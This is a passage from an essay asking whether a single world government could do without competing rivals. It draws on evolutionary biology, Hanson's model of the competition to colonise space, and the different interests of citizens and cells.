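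Even when all the assumptions hold, the 99% is less reassuring than it looks. On average only 3.7 of the ten remain free, so a person picked at random has a 37% chance of living in a free one, the same chance of being free as under a singleton. Having ten protects against losing everything at once.

That protection also runs out, as the last row shows, unless something replaces the wholes that fall. Animal populations last because survivors breed and replace the dead. A world of separate states would need an equivalent, such as liberating a captured neighbour or founding new states.

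### Design in place of selection

People can foresee a failure and design against it, which genes cannot do. The calculation above treats the yearly risk as constant, but a well-run singleton might keep reducing it, as in Bostrom's plan for distant settlements. If the risk fell by 1% of its value every year, the singleton would have a 90% chance of remaining free forever. Waring and colleagues point out that existing models of how societies learn to manage resources leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict.

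However, designers also need to find out whether their designs work. Engineers can build a bridge that stands the first time partly because so many earlier bridges fell down. A singleton could try out a new court, tax or police force in one region before adopting it everywhere. But it could not learn this way what happens when the supreme agency itself goes wrong, because a region in a trial still has a higher authority to rescue it.

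A singleton could preserve some competition within itself. Waring and colleagues note that groups already compete peacefully in markets and for research grants, with useful results, and they suggest designing similar contests to find better ways for societies to cooperate. The Price equation allows for this. If the two groups of ten were regions of one singleton, the more cooperative region would grow faster and cooperation would rise across the whole.

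Lenton also describes a computer model, Tangled Nature, that gives some support to internal variety. Its species help or harm one another and can improve or degrade their shared environment. Runs that begin with more species, but the same number of individuals, tend to end with larger populations and a better environment, because there are more ways to form a productive core of species. Simulated species are very different from human societies, though.

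Internal competition also doesn't test the agency that sets the rules. It might show which region has the best schools, but not whether another world government would do better than the present one. If the central agency rewarded loyalty, the most loyal regions would do best, and the competition would strengthen the agency's hold on power.

A singleton would also inherit courts, audits and elections that people developed while states were competing, much as all later life inherited the workings of a cell that once had rivals. Its designers could study states that failed. But some safeguards worked only because there were neighbouring states. One was people's ability to leave, which citizens of a world state would not have. East Germany built a wall to stop its citizens from leaving for the West. After Hungary opened its border in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way, and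 their government fell within months.

### How settling space could restore rivals

Dawkins required planets that reproduce, and people might one day meet that requirement by settling other stars. A settlement that sent out its own settlers would have offspring, which could differ and compete.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what such competition might favour. Small ships that he calls seeds travel to new star systems, build colonies and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it.

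At the front of the expansion, selection then favours speed above everything else. Suppose that each colony at the front produced two surviving colonies. Some colonists could give up part of this growth in order to move on faster, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This goes on until there is no more growth to give up. Hanson writes the result as

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad G \ge 1$$

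where *x* is the distance from a colony to its daughter colonies, *T* is the time between generations, and *G* is the number of surviving daughter colonies per colony. At the front, *G* ends up at exactly 1. However many seeds a colony launches, only one on average survives to found another colony.

The losses could be enormous. If a colony launches a trillion seeds and one gets through, each seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving. Halving the danger at every point along the way raises this chance to its square root, one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. Halving the danger again would reduce the number needed to a thousand.

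Settlement would therefore bring back reproduction and selection between wholes. It might also bring back selection for good internal controls, since a colony full of defectors would probably launch fewer seeds. But a colony whose contented people stayed put would leave no descendants at the frontier, however well it governed itself.

It isn't clear how strong this selection would be. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. If ships could cross very long distances, there would be only a few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

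A singleton would have strong reasons to prevent any of this. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* argues that independent colonies could undo a central government's solutions to problems such as population growth, so the government would want to ban or tightly control settlement. Control would be difficult at such distances, because a colony 100 light years away would have to wait at least 200 years for an answer from Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe to prevent what it calls "galactic anarchy".

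If such controls worked, the singleton would still have no rivals, however many stars it covered. If they failed while the colonies could still reach one another, it would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Colonies too far apart to affect each other would be like the 1,000 separate worlds in the example above. Some would last longer than others, but none could rescue or replace another.

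### The interests of the parts

Selection aside, people also differ from cells because harm can matter to them. As far as anyone knows, a liver cell feels nothing and wants nothing, so being restrained or killed doesn't matter to it. A body can therefore police its cells in ways that would be monstrous in a government. A cell with damaged DNA may kill itself even though it might never have become cancerous. The body can usually grow replacements, even if it loses a thousand harmless cells for every dangerous one, whereas a state that treated suspects this way would be killing innocent people in the same proportion.

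People care about their own lives, their children and their friends, and many would want to criticise their government or move away from it. Waring and colleagues suggest that a completed human transition would bring total cooperation, and that presumably only some members would reproduce, as among ants and bees. Such a society would be a success by the biological definition, even though most of the people in it would have lost something they cared about deeply.

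Waring and colleagues describe this outcome as hypothetical and do not recommend it. Mind Matters' *A Darwinian Argument for a Global Government* accuses them of wanting a single global society and using evolution to justify it. This misreads them, since they think states could manage the climate without a transition. But it would be a fair criticism of anyone who favoured a singleton simply because it seemed to be the next transition.

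Biologists call the origin of the complex cell a major transition because it changed what selection acts on, not because it was good for the bacteria that became mitochondria. Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He argues that one could be good because it could solve global coordination problems. It would not have to be an organism to do that. A world government that prevented war but let people argue, move around and have as many children as they wanted would not be much like a body, and its citizens would have no reason to want it to be.
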